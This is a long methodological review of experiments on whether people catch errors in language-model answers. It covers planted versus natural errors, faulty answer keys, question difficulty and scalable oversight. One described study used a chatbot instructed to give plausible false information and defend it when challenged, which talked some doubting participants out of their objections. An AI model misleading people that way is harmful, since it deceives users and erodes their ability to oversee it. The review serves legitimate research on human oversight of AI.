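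Warning people does not make them sceptical either. IAI's *When to believe lies* summarises hundreds of experiments in which people tried to tell truths from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and they believed more often than they doubted, even though the researchers had warned them about possible deceit. Lies are harder to detect than most model errors, because participants can often compare a model's answer with something they know. On his website, Levine defines this "truth bias" to include both actively believing a message and passively presuming it to be honest. An experiment that requires participants to judge each answer can measure active belief, but it gives them little chance to presume honesty passively.

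Passive presumption matters most when people are trying to get something done. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers as its own. It mentions a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

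Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification (checking it against another source, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). According to their table of 18 studies, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. They also found few studies of organisations' own advisors in real settings, so nobody yet knows whether a company's name on the chatbot makes people less careful.

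An experimenter could measure all of these on a mock airline website whose chatbot misstates the baggage allowance. The site's log would show whether a participant tried to verify the chatbot's answer by opening the baggage page, and her booking would show whether she relied on it. The experimenter would have to wait until she had finished to ask whether she doubted the answer, because asking earlier would create doubts.

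Surveys cannot replace such an experiment. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. But someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully report checking. People may also be more likely to remember the times they checked than the many times it didn't occur to them.

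### Free use: an experiment with 77 participants

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people from two universities a chatbot built on GPT-4 and instructed it to supply plausible false information and defend it when challenged. GPT-4 is an old model, but its own error rate matters little here because the researchers planted the errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

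- In the quiz, they ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong order.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot altered 11 details. For example, it claimed that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates".
- They collected information for a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false claims to offer, such as wrong admission prices, and participants could check them with a search engine.

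The researchers scored over-reliance from the finished work, then searched the activity logs for behaviour associated with high or low scores. For the summary and the trip, the score was the fraction of planted errors that appeared in the participant's text. For the quiz, the score was how much further the participant's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it, rescaled so that the lowest difference in the group became 0 and the highest became 1.

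These scores are not over-reliance rates in the usual sense. A quiz score of 0 doesn't mean that the chatbot had no influence. For example, if the differences had run from −1 to 3 places, a participant who did equally well with and without the chatbot would have scored 0.25. In the other tasks, a participant could score 0 by writing a short text that included none of the false details. The trip-planning chatbot made its false claims only when asked about the relevant topics, so some participants may never have seen some of the errors. Nobody counted the correct details that participants discarded, so the experiment has no false alarm rate.

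A designer can avoid most of this by sorting every planted error as kept, corrected, left out, or never shown. Only a correction is good evidence that the participant noticed something. Sorting a sample of correct details the same way would give the false alarm rate.

A browser extension logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers split the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Of the 154 groups, 18 passed the researchers' checks and came from people with clearly high or low over-reliance scores.

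In trip planning, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the summary task, high scorers scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, while low scorers edited individual words and phrases. Low scorers also tended to read the task page carefully at the start of the summary and trip tasks. In the quiz, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while low scorers read its response and then ranked the items themselves.

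Some of these findings are close to circular. If a participant pastes in a paragraph with a false price, the finished plan contains that price, so pasting is partly the outcome being measured and only partly a sign of inattention. Reading the task first is more informative because it does not directly affect the score, but motivated participants may both read more carefully and catch more errors.

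Nine participants in the quiz paused for a long time and then typed and deleted follow-up questions to the chatbot. They had high over-reliance scores. One recalled, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". These participants seem to have had doubts and then lost them, which their finished work alone would not reveal. Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to persist, so we can't tell from this study how often this happens in ordinary use.

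When participants use a model freely, the result also depends on much besides error detection. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios with older models such as GPT-4o. The participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models working alone did so in 94.9%. The models alone were right so often that missed errors can't be the main reason for the participants' low score. Something went wrong in the conversations, but researchers can't tell what from the final answers.

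### A verdict or a diagnosis

In an invented example, a model summarises a lease for a property manager. The lease requires 90 days' notice, but the summary says 60. The summary correctly states that the deposit is six weeks' rent. A reviewer rejects the summary because she believes the deposit should be four weeks' rent. The answer key lists the summary as wrong, so the researcher credits her with detecting the error. In a real office, a colleague acting on her objection would have changed the correct deposit, and the tenant would still have been given the wrong notice period.

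The false alarm rate gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If reviewers find imaginary faults in 10 of 100 correct answers, they probably find them in about as many wrong ones. If the catch rate is 40% and imagining a fault is independent of spotting the real one, reviewers spotted the real error in about 33 of 100 wrong answers and found only an imaginary fault in the other 7 they caught.

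Su and colleagues gave each of 398 participants eight AI-written passages about the four-day working week, along with the source summaries. Four of the passages contained an error that the researchers had instructed a model to make. Besides judging whether each passage was sound, participants classified the error, stated their confidence and could quote an excerpt. They caught 779 of 1,592 flawed passages, or 49%.

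In 78% to 90% of these catches, depending on the experimental group, participants named the right type of error, either misreported evidence or an unjustified conclusion. With only two types, a random guess is right half the time. If participants who didn't know the type guessed at random, they were guessing in 20% to 44% of the catches. The accuracy scores also didn't depend on the quoted excerpts, so a participant could get credit for naming the right type while objecting to the wrong sentence.

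Asking participants to diagnose the error has drawbacks. They may rightly sense that something is wrong without being able to explain it, and in a one-word answer there is no specific part to point to. The request also makes people read more closely than they otherwise would. If only those who reject an answer have to explain themselves, accepting is faster, so both the catch rate and the false alarm rate will probably fall. The designer can make the effort more equal by asking those who accept to quote the sentence that persuaded them most. The paper should report both the share of wrong answers that participants rejected and the share that they rejected for the right reason.

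### Disclosure, deception and debriefing

Researchers can say nothing about errors, or they can tell participants that the model may be wrong, that some of the answers are wrong, or how many are wrong. The more they disclose, the more the task resembles an inspection. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. Liu and colleagues' consent form described a study of "interaction behaviors" and did not mention errors.

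A general notice may be a good compromise. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. This suggests that an experimenter can give participants an honest notice without much changing what they do. But this is only one trial and other groups may respond differently, so the experimenter should run a pilot comparing participants with and without the notice.

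Not telling participants that some answers contain planted errors is a milder deception than falsely telling them that experts have checked the answers. The false assurance also distorts the measurement, because people outside the experiment would not have that reason to trust the model. Participants can agree at the start to learn some details only at the end, although this may make a few of them suspicious.

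The debriefing should list every false claim next to the correct information. After Liu and colleagues' trip-planning task, for instance, telling participants that "some" of the information about Copenhagen was false would not be enough, because a participant might remember a wrong price without knowing it was planted. A full list matters far more for medical or legal content. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know the experiment's purpose.

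Experimenters should ask about suspicion just before the debriefing, starting with general questions that don't hint at errors, such as "How did you use the assistant?" A direct question like "Did you think any of its information was false?" can lead participants to claim doubts they never had. Liu and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants whether they found the system deceptive. They write in one place that participants filled it in after all the tasks, and in another that they did so after each one. If participants filled it in after each task, the first questionnaire could have made them suspicious for the rest of the session.

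For the same reason, a researcher gets only one clean measurement of unprompted detection from each participant, so the study needs many participants. To estimate a catch rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, she needs around 250 people who each see one wrong answer. Kim and colleagues, who asked for an answer on every trial, got 1,232 judgments of wrong answers from 308 people.

### Matching the task to the research question

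Accept-or-reject verdicts suit research on people whose job is to inspect outputs, such as the raters who supply training data, because they already look for errors. If their corrections go into the next version of a document or program, participants should also have to locate the error. Graded ratings are best for comparing how well two groups tell right answers from wrong ones, or how well people do so when answers are presented in two different ways. Having participants answer first suits settings where professionals form their own view before consulting the system, as when a doctor reads a scan and then looks at the software's opinion. To measure how many errors go unnoticed by customers, students and office workers who ask a chatbot for something they need, researchers have to let participants use the answers freely, without telling them to look for errors.

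To find out why people miss errors, a researcher can combine two tasks. Participants first use the model for a job, with no mention of errors. They then reread the same answers and mark the ones they think are wrong. If they miss an error the first time and mark it the second time, they could have spotted it but probably weren't looking, and a well-timed reminder to check might help. If they miss it both times, a reminder is unlikely to be enough, and they may need a source to check against. Because a second reading may itself help people find errors, a separate group should do only the marking.

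## Choosing where the errors come from: natural, planted or produced on instruction

Any experiment on error detection needs some wrong answers. A designer can collect mistakes that a model made without being told to, edit correct answers to make them wrong, or instruct a model to write wrong ones. The choice affects how hard the errors are to spot and whether the catch rate is any guide to errors outside the experiment.

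Researchers who test error-detection software also have to choose where the errors come from. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts test collections into natural errors, errors elicited under deliberately arranged conditions, and constructed errors. It argues that a score depends on both the software and the collection, so scores from differently built collections are not directly comparable. A catch rate likewise depends on both the participants and the errors they saw.

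### Collecting a model's own mistakes

To collect natural errors, the designer asks a current model a large set of questions, using the settings that ordinary users get, and compares its answers with an answer key. She checks by hand every answer the key marks as wrong, then draws the experiment's wrong answers at random from the confirmed errors. If she picks the most striking errors instead, she is no longer measuring how people handle the model's typical mistakes.

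Natural errors are realistic but expensive. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which builds a test for error-detection software, avoids them because they are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are costly to label. If a model gets 95% of questions right, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 2,000 questions. In a long answer, someone also has to locate the error and check for others.

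Natural errors also lack a matching correct answer to the same question. Models tend to make more errors on obscure questions than on familiar ones, so participants who distrust any answer about an obscure subject would reject more wrong answers than correct ones, even if they noticed no errors.

Some models answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, so asking it many times can produce a right and a wrong answer to compare. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with problems from programming competitions, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They kept pairs of solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed, then gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running the code. Both solutions came from the model and were for the same problem, so the contractors could not succeed just by recognising a hard problem.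 The method leaves out every question that the model always gets wrong, and those errors may be harder or easier to spot than the rest.

### Editing a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. The designer changes the year to 1942 in a second version and randomly assigns each participant to one of the two. Any difference between the groups' judgments is due to the edit or to chance. She also knows where the error is, so she can check whether participants object to the right detail.

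A planted error has to fit the surrounding text. If an answer says that construction began in 1923 and took nine years, changing the completion date creates a contradiction that participants can catch by subtraction. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had this problem when they removed facts from clinical notes to create omissions. Of the 1,791 facts they mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, but only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

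The size of a planted error largely determines how many people catch it. If a bridge opened in 1932, hardly anyone would notice a text that said 1933, while many people would balk at 1732. Without a rule for how far off the false year should be, the designer's choice of year partly determines the experiment's result.

People also find some kinds of error easier to invent than others. Software engineers have planted ("seeded") bugs in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real bugs their testers miss, but the mistakes that programmers make without noticing are hard to make on purpose. Summarising experience with seeding, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) report in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that people tend to seed simple faults and may overlook kinds that occur naturally.

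### Instructing a model to be wrong

The designer can also choose a wrong answer and tell a model to defend it as if it were true. Su and colleagues instructed a model to produce their flawed passages, and Liu and colleagues' chatbot had a standing instruction to misinform. Each response needs checking, because the model may refuse, hint that it is playing a role, or argue for something that turns out to be true.

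Instructing a model to write a wrong answer is easy, and the supporting text usually fits the false claim better than when someone quickly edits an error into a correct answer. The designer can also ask for a correct answer of the same length and style to go with each wrong one. However, a model told to be wrong may write differently from one that is simply mistaken. It might argue more persuasively, add dramatic details that give the error away, or leave out the hesitation or muddled reasoning that sometimes accompanies a natural error. The designer therefore can't tell from the instruction alone whether these errors will be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

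### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that people had already caught

To train CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code written by ChatGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it during a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. Another set of code contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a human rater had already pointed out.

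In McAleese and colleagues' study, the inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. But the contractors had screened the inserted bugs for difficulty, while every natural bug in the set had been easy enough for somebody to find. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to catch than natural ones.

An invented example shows how much the second kind of selection matters. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of easy and hard bugs, and reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. They catch 50% of its bugs overall. If a researcher collects only the bugs that a first reviewer caught, four in five are easy, and a second reviewer will catch 68% of them. Errors that users have reported or posted online are also biased toward those that are easy to catch.

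Both sets were old ChatGPT code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the bugs of current models. The paper is more useful on method. Contractors agreed much better about the quality of a critique when they could compare it with a description of a known bug, which is an advantage of planting bugs. But CriticGPT, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were distributed quite differently from natural ones, and suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs.

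### Software and people react differently to planted errors

Aurigemma and Panko found a very large gap between how well software detects natural and seeded errors, but little sign of one for people. They used spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company. The students had made 97 errors in 44 of the spreadsheets.

Five students, who knew where the errors were, ran two auditing programs on the spreadsheets and recorded whether the programs usefully flagged each error. They recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities, or about 0.5%. Aurigemma and Panko contrast this with 50 to 80% in earlier studies with seeded errors. The earlier results were more mixed than that range suggests. Four programs scored between 27% and 84% in one study they describe, and eleven programs averaged 27% in another, though these figures are all still far above 0.5%.

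Another 44 students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), which is within the 50 to 80% that people typically find when researchers seed the errors. That range is so wide that a 20-point difference could go unnoticed, and the spreadsheets and participants differed between studies.

The kind of error probably explains the software's failure. In 84% of cases the student had the wrong idea of what to calculate, and a formula that correctly carries out a wrong idea contains nothing unusual for an auditing program to detect. The rest were slips, such as typing the wrong number. Human inspectors found 48% of the wrong ideas and 69% of the slips. At those rates, they would have caught about 66% of all errors if 84% had been slips and the rest wrong ideas.

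An earlier study by Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) suggests the opposite. They inspected 50 spreadsheets used by businesses, and automated tools found about 82% of the errors they recorded. Aurigemma and Panko offer two explanations: their own study did not test the mapping feature, which found many of those errors, and Powell and colleagues may have missed many wrong ideas because they inspected each spreadsheet for only 3.25 hours on average. Nobody knew the total number of errors in the business spreadsheets, so the 82% is a share of the recorded errors, not of all errors.

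The results of recent tests of software that detects language model errors also depend on how the errors were made. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of detecting fabricated references, GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 on references made by altering real ones but 0.66 on references written by a language model. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports detection rates of 88 to 97% on HaluEval, a widely used collection of model-written false answers, but only 69 to 78% on false answers written by people. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that errors made by swapping answers between questions were trivially easy for software to detect. The paper then uses HaluEval as its example of real errors, so how a collection was made is worth checking before trusting the label "real".

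People and software also seem to differ in medicine. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three audits of clinical notes drafted by AI systems. A designer who plants only false statements would leave out the most common natural error. Fox and colleagues also had language models score a flawed note and an otherwise identical intact one. The models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

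Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught the omissions at roughly the same rate as the objective errors, so they did not show this weakness. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different documents and omissions, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on a language model to estimate how hard her planted errors will be for people to catch.

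### Slightly false and grossly false answers, with and without a warning

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the severity of instructed errors can change the catch rate. The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, write three answers to each. For the genuine answer, they asked the question directly and checked the response against other sources. For the two false answers, they told the model it was playing a game it could win by making things up. They asked for subtle fabrications in the "minor" version and substantial, noticeable ones in the "major" version.

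One question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer is white, the minor version is "a pale violet hue" and the major version is "a brilliant shade of neon green". The major version also describes the colour as a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. Models do not usually make mistakes like that when asked a plain question.

The 419 participants each saw 18 questions, with six answers of each kind. They could like, dislike or share an answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. For 212 of them, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no warning beside the answers.

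The paper reports the share of answers that participants judged correctly and the share they were unsure about. They judged the rest wrongly, and for genuine answers that share is the false alarm rate.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors caught | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major errors caught | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| d′ for minor errors | 0.70 | 0.93 |
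| d′ for major errors | 1.32 | 1.59 |

Without the warning, the same participants caught major errors almost twice as often as minor ones on the same questions. If the researchers had tested only minor errors, they could have reported that people catch a quarter of a model's errors, and if they had tested only major ones, half. Neither figure estimates the catch rate for GPT-3.5's natural errors, because the researchers asked for both kinds of error.

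Participants did clearly better than guessing on both kinds of error, with a d′ of at least 0.70, though they missed many. Nahar, Seo and colleagues describe these catch rates as at or below chance, which would be true if participants had to choose between "right" and "wrong", where guessing gives 50%. But participants could also say they were unsure, and they did so for about a quarter of the false answers.

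The warning helped people tell false answers from genuine ones. Participants who saw it rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate, while their ratings of genuine answers hardly changed (3.97 without the warning and 4.00 with it). The rise in d′ also supports this, although it was calculated from pooled percentages and has no margin of error. The warning also led people to dislike more of the false answers, but it did not significantly change how often they liked or shared them.

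The result may not apply to natural errors. When asked why they judged answers false, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims and 58% mentioned logical errors. A warning may prompt people to look for such signs, and an answer about secret space agencies contains many of them. According to the ethics statement, participants were also told that the texts could include false content. If they were told this before the task, the experiment compared a reminder beside each answer with a general notice, so it provides little evidence about people who receive no warning.

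### When the answer key is wrong

Even a carefully collected set of natural errors can contain many correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions. About 28 of the model's 950 correct answers will disagree with the key, as will nearly all of its 50 wrong ones. About 78 answers are therefore marked wrong, and over a third of them are correct.

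If participants reject 40% of the real errors and 10% of the correct answers, they will reject only about 29% of the 78 answers marked wrong. The false alarm rate hardly changes, because almost all the answers marked correct really are correct. The measured d′ falls from 1.03 to about 0.73, which makes participants look worse at detecting errors than they are.

The problem grows as models improve. The next table uses the same 3% of faulty keys and the same participants.

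| Real errors in 1,000 answers | Answers marked wrong | Share of these that are correct | Measured catch rate (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 220 | 11% | 37% |
| 50 | about 78 | 37% | 29% |
| 20 | about 49 | 60% | 22% |

A researcher who repeats the experiment with each new model could therefore see the catch rate fall and conclude that the remaining errors are becoming more convincing, when only the proportion of false errors has changed.

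An error rate of 3% in reference labels is realistic. For *LongBanana* (2026), a test of image generation, experts labelled whether images met a list of requirements, and a random audit of 5,604 of their final labels corrected 3.34%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined seven language model benchmarks. It flagged questions on which stronger models agreed with the answer key less often than weaker ones did, which suggests a fault in the key. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 made most of these classifications, so they may contain errors too.

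Audits of image recognition datasets also find that faulty labels are concentrated among models' apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures. For each of the five most accurate models, 42 to 48% of apparent errors were on pictures flagged as mislabelled. These figures depend partly on automated judges, which missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

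Answer keys can be wrong in several ways. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a medical calculation test in which one answer was apparently based on a haemoglobin value mistaken for albumin. Another question had no right answer because it asked for a high blood sugar correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low. Land and Bikel found that new benchmarks often copy old ones, including their mistakes.

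An expert's text isn't necessarily a reliable answer key either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note.

The designer can remove nearly all the damage in this example by rechecking only the 78 answers marked wrong, rather than all 1,000. Two people should look up each answer independently, without seeing the key, and drop any question on which they can't agree. With long answers, it's also worth checking a sample of the supposedly correct ones. McAleese and colleagues had a second contractor rate answers that a first had called flawless, and the second rated 6% of them poorly.

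Planting errors makes the answer key easier to build but doesn't guarantee that it's correct. Land and Bikel list deliberate error injection among the sources of bad labels, because the altered answer may still be the better one. The unaltered answer can also be wrong. In one of Nahar, Seo and colleagues' examples, the genuine answer says Napoleon was slightly shorter than the average for his time, whereas historians commonly describe him as average or a little taller.

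### Checking planted errors before using them

Experts who don't know which errors were planted can judge whether the planted ones look real. The designer mixes planted errors with natural ones, tells the experts that every answer is wrong, and asks which errors somebody made on purpose. The experts' verdicts on the natural errors matter as much as those on the planted ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators took 164 of 196 model-written programs (84%) for human students' work, but annotators who called almost every program human would have produced the same figure.

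In the same study, annotators rated the model's mistakes as more plausible than the students' own (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5), largely because each was a single clean, textbook-like bug. The students' programs had a wider and messier range of mistakes, and 28% did not fit any of the named categories. A set of planted errors can therefore differ from the natural mix even when each error is believable. The designer should first classify a random sample of natural errors, then plant each kind in similar proportions.

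A pretest shows how hard the errors are to catch. People similar to the participants, but not taking part in the main experiment, judge both the planted errors and the correct versions. If nobody catches an error even with a source in front of them, the answer may not be wrong. If everybody catches it without a source, the surrounding text may give it away. The designer should be careful about discarding the other errors because of their difficulty. Keeping only those that fewer than half of the pretest group catch largely guarantees a low catch rate in the main experiment. It is better to pretest natural errors as well and choose planted ones with a similar spread of difficulty.

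Comparing planted errors with natural ones requires enough natural errors from a current model. *HALLMARK* compared references made up for its tests with real fabrications and found no significant difference for six of nine types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, and it rightly notes that this result does not show the two are equivalent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 50%, a designer needs nearly 400 independent judgments of natural errors and as many of planted ones. Those judgments should cover dozens of different errors, since 400 people judging the same five would reveal little about any others.

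The most direct way to check whether results from planted errors hold for natural ones is to include natural errors in the main experiment and report their catch rate separately. Most of the errors can still be planted when the aim is to compare two interfaces or two warnings, because both groups see the same ones. The separate catch rates will show if a warning helps people catch the planted errors but not the natural ones.

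## Selecting the questions and accounting for what participants already know

The same people can catch nearly all of a model's errors or hardly any, depending on the questions. Suppose participants reject answers they know are wrong and accept all others without examining them. On two-choice questions, they might produce these invented results.

| Questions | Participants who know the answer | Right answers without the model | Catch rate |
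|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Moderate | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Far beyond them | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody in this example evaluated a response. The catch rate measures what people already know when the questions are easy, and how readily they defer to the model when the questions are far too hard for them.

A designer can estimate how much of a catch rate comes from knowledge by correcting the unaided baseline for guessing:

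share who know = (unaided accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

The guessing rate is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If participants catch a share of errors far above the estimated share who know the answer, and rarely reject correct answers, they probably noticed something in the responses. The estimate is too low when some people firmly believe a wrong answer. The knowers in the opening section got 65% right without the model, which gives an estimate of 30%, although 40% of them knew the answer. A catch rate slightly above the estimate is therefore weak evidence that participants noticed anything in the responses.

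The best questions for studying evaluation have answers that people don't know from memory but can check by reasoning. Few people know what share of South Americans live in Brazil, but if the response gives the populations of Brazil and South America, anyone can check the share by dividing one by the other.

Choosing questions because the model gets them wrong can misstate how often people catch errors in everyday use, since both the questions and the errors may be unusual. Designers may still choose this way because good models make few errors on ordinary questions. Suppose 60% of a model's errors in everyday use concern familiar subjects, where people catch half of them, and 40% concern obscure subjects, where people catch a tenth. People then catch 34% of the errors overall. If a designer takes her questions from a very hard test, where 90% of the errors concern obscure subjects, the same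 people will catch 14%.

### How distrust of hard questions can look like error detection

Natural errors also raise the problem, noted earlier, that models err more often on hard questions. Suppose a participant looks only at the question and gives every answer to an easy question a 90% chance of being correct, and every answer to a hard question a 50% chance.

| Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Her rating of every answer |
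|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 hard | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The correct answer has the higher rating in 4,500 of the 8,400 possible pairs, and the ratings tie in 3,400, so her AUC is 0.74. She achieves this AUC and perfect calibration without reading any of the answers. Her AUC is 0.5 within the easy questions and within the hard ones.

Her 0.74 is much higher than the 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues measured in people who read ordinary explanations. The questions in that study also varied in difficulty, so part of the 0.59 may reflect participants' reactions to the questions.

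Distrusting answers to hard questions is sensible in daily life, and a researcher who only wants to know whether people trust the right answers can count it as a success. But it doesn't help people tell a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question, or notice when a model gets an easy question wrong.

Researchers who build error-detection software have found the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of a score that has an AUC of 0.9 across twenty responses, ten to each of two questions, but only 0.5 within each question. They then tested five models on mathematics and science questions. The models' certainty was better at identifying the questions they tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to one question. For one model, certainty was almost useless for separating responses to the same question.

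A question alone can help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that software can predict errors from a question's subject, if the model is strong in science and weak in history, or from its format, because a model can guess the answer to a two-choice question. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that features of the prompt alone predicted errors with an AUC of about 0.6 when a model answered general-knowledge questions, but found no such relationship when the model had to extract the answer from a text. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), the strength of the stimulus alone predicted whether a model was right on two perceptual tasks, with AUCs of 0.95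 and 0.91.

### Matching a correct and a wrong answer to the same question

The remedy is to prepare a correct and a wrong answer to every question and show them to different participants. The designer makes two lists and randomly assigns each participant to one. In list A, the odd-numbered questions have correct answers and the even-numbered ones have wrong answers, and list B has the reverse. Nobody sees both answers to a question, because the contradiction would reveal that one is wrong.

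Someone who rates answers only by the difficulty of the question might still score above 0.5 on one list, if the harder questions happen to have the wrong answers. But she would score equally far below 0.5 on the other list, so the two scores average 0.5. An average clearly above 0.5 must come from the answers or from what participants already knew. Matching doesn't remove prior knowledge, so the designer still needs the unaided baseline.

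Designers can easily prepare matched correct and incorrect answers to the same question by planting errors. With natural errors, they can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), which tests software rather than people, has the same restriction when it compares responses within a question. It also reports the ordinary AUC.

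If matching would exclude too many questions, the designer can compare correct and wrong answers only within groups of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for methods that estimate whether a model's attempt at a task succeeded. The paper's own method beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 in AUC overall, but by only 0.05 within groups of equal difficulty. Grouping controls for difficulty only to the extent that the designer can measure it accurately.

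A designer can also ask a separate group to estimate, from the questions alone, how likely the model is to get each one right. If their estimates give an AUC of 0.57, and people who read the answers reach 0.59, reading the answers helped very little. Seo and colleagues apply similar logic to software, estimating how well the questions alone predict errors and subtracting that from the total. The subtraction is approximate because someone who notices a flaw in an answer may also have distrusted the question.

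### People and a model who together beat either alone

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues asked whether people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model that knows more than they do. They chose tasks on which the model should outperform ordinary people but not experts, an approach called sandwiching. Researchers can then check the ordinary people's answers against those of experts or an existing answer key.

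One task used MMLU, a collection of four-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, where questions are about a short story of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, which was too little time to read the whole story. They could question the model in any way they liked. The model was a chat assistant that is now very old. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

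| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People working with the model did about 10 points better than the model at its best. Participants reported testing it by asking about each option separately, requesting individual facts before asking for an answer, and restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

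But people could have achieved the MMLU result without detecting any errors. Corrected for guessing, their unaided score of 57.2% suggests that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, and the model was right on 57.2% of these, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people didn't know, which would lower the prediction, while better prompting could raise it to 80%.

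Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise, and that this may explain some of the improvement. In the MMLU transcripts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was larger in a replication that Bowman and colleagues had run with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8). If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

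The transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem, because hard questions may cause both long conversations and wrong answers. Suppose people send one message about each easy question and get 90% of them right, but send six about each hard question and get 60% right. If they would have got only 45% of the hard questions right without the conversation, it helped them a lot, even though longer conversations go with more mistakes. Having people answer each question unaided just before the conversation would help show whether it improved their answers, but Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the assisted and unaided conditions.

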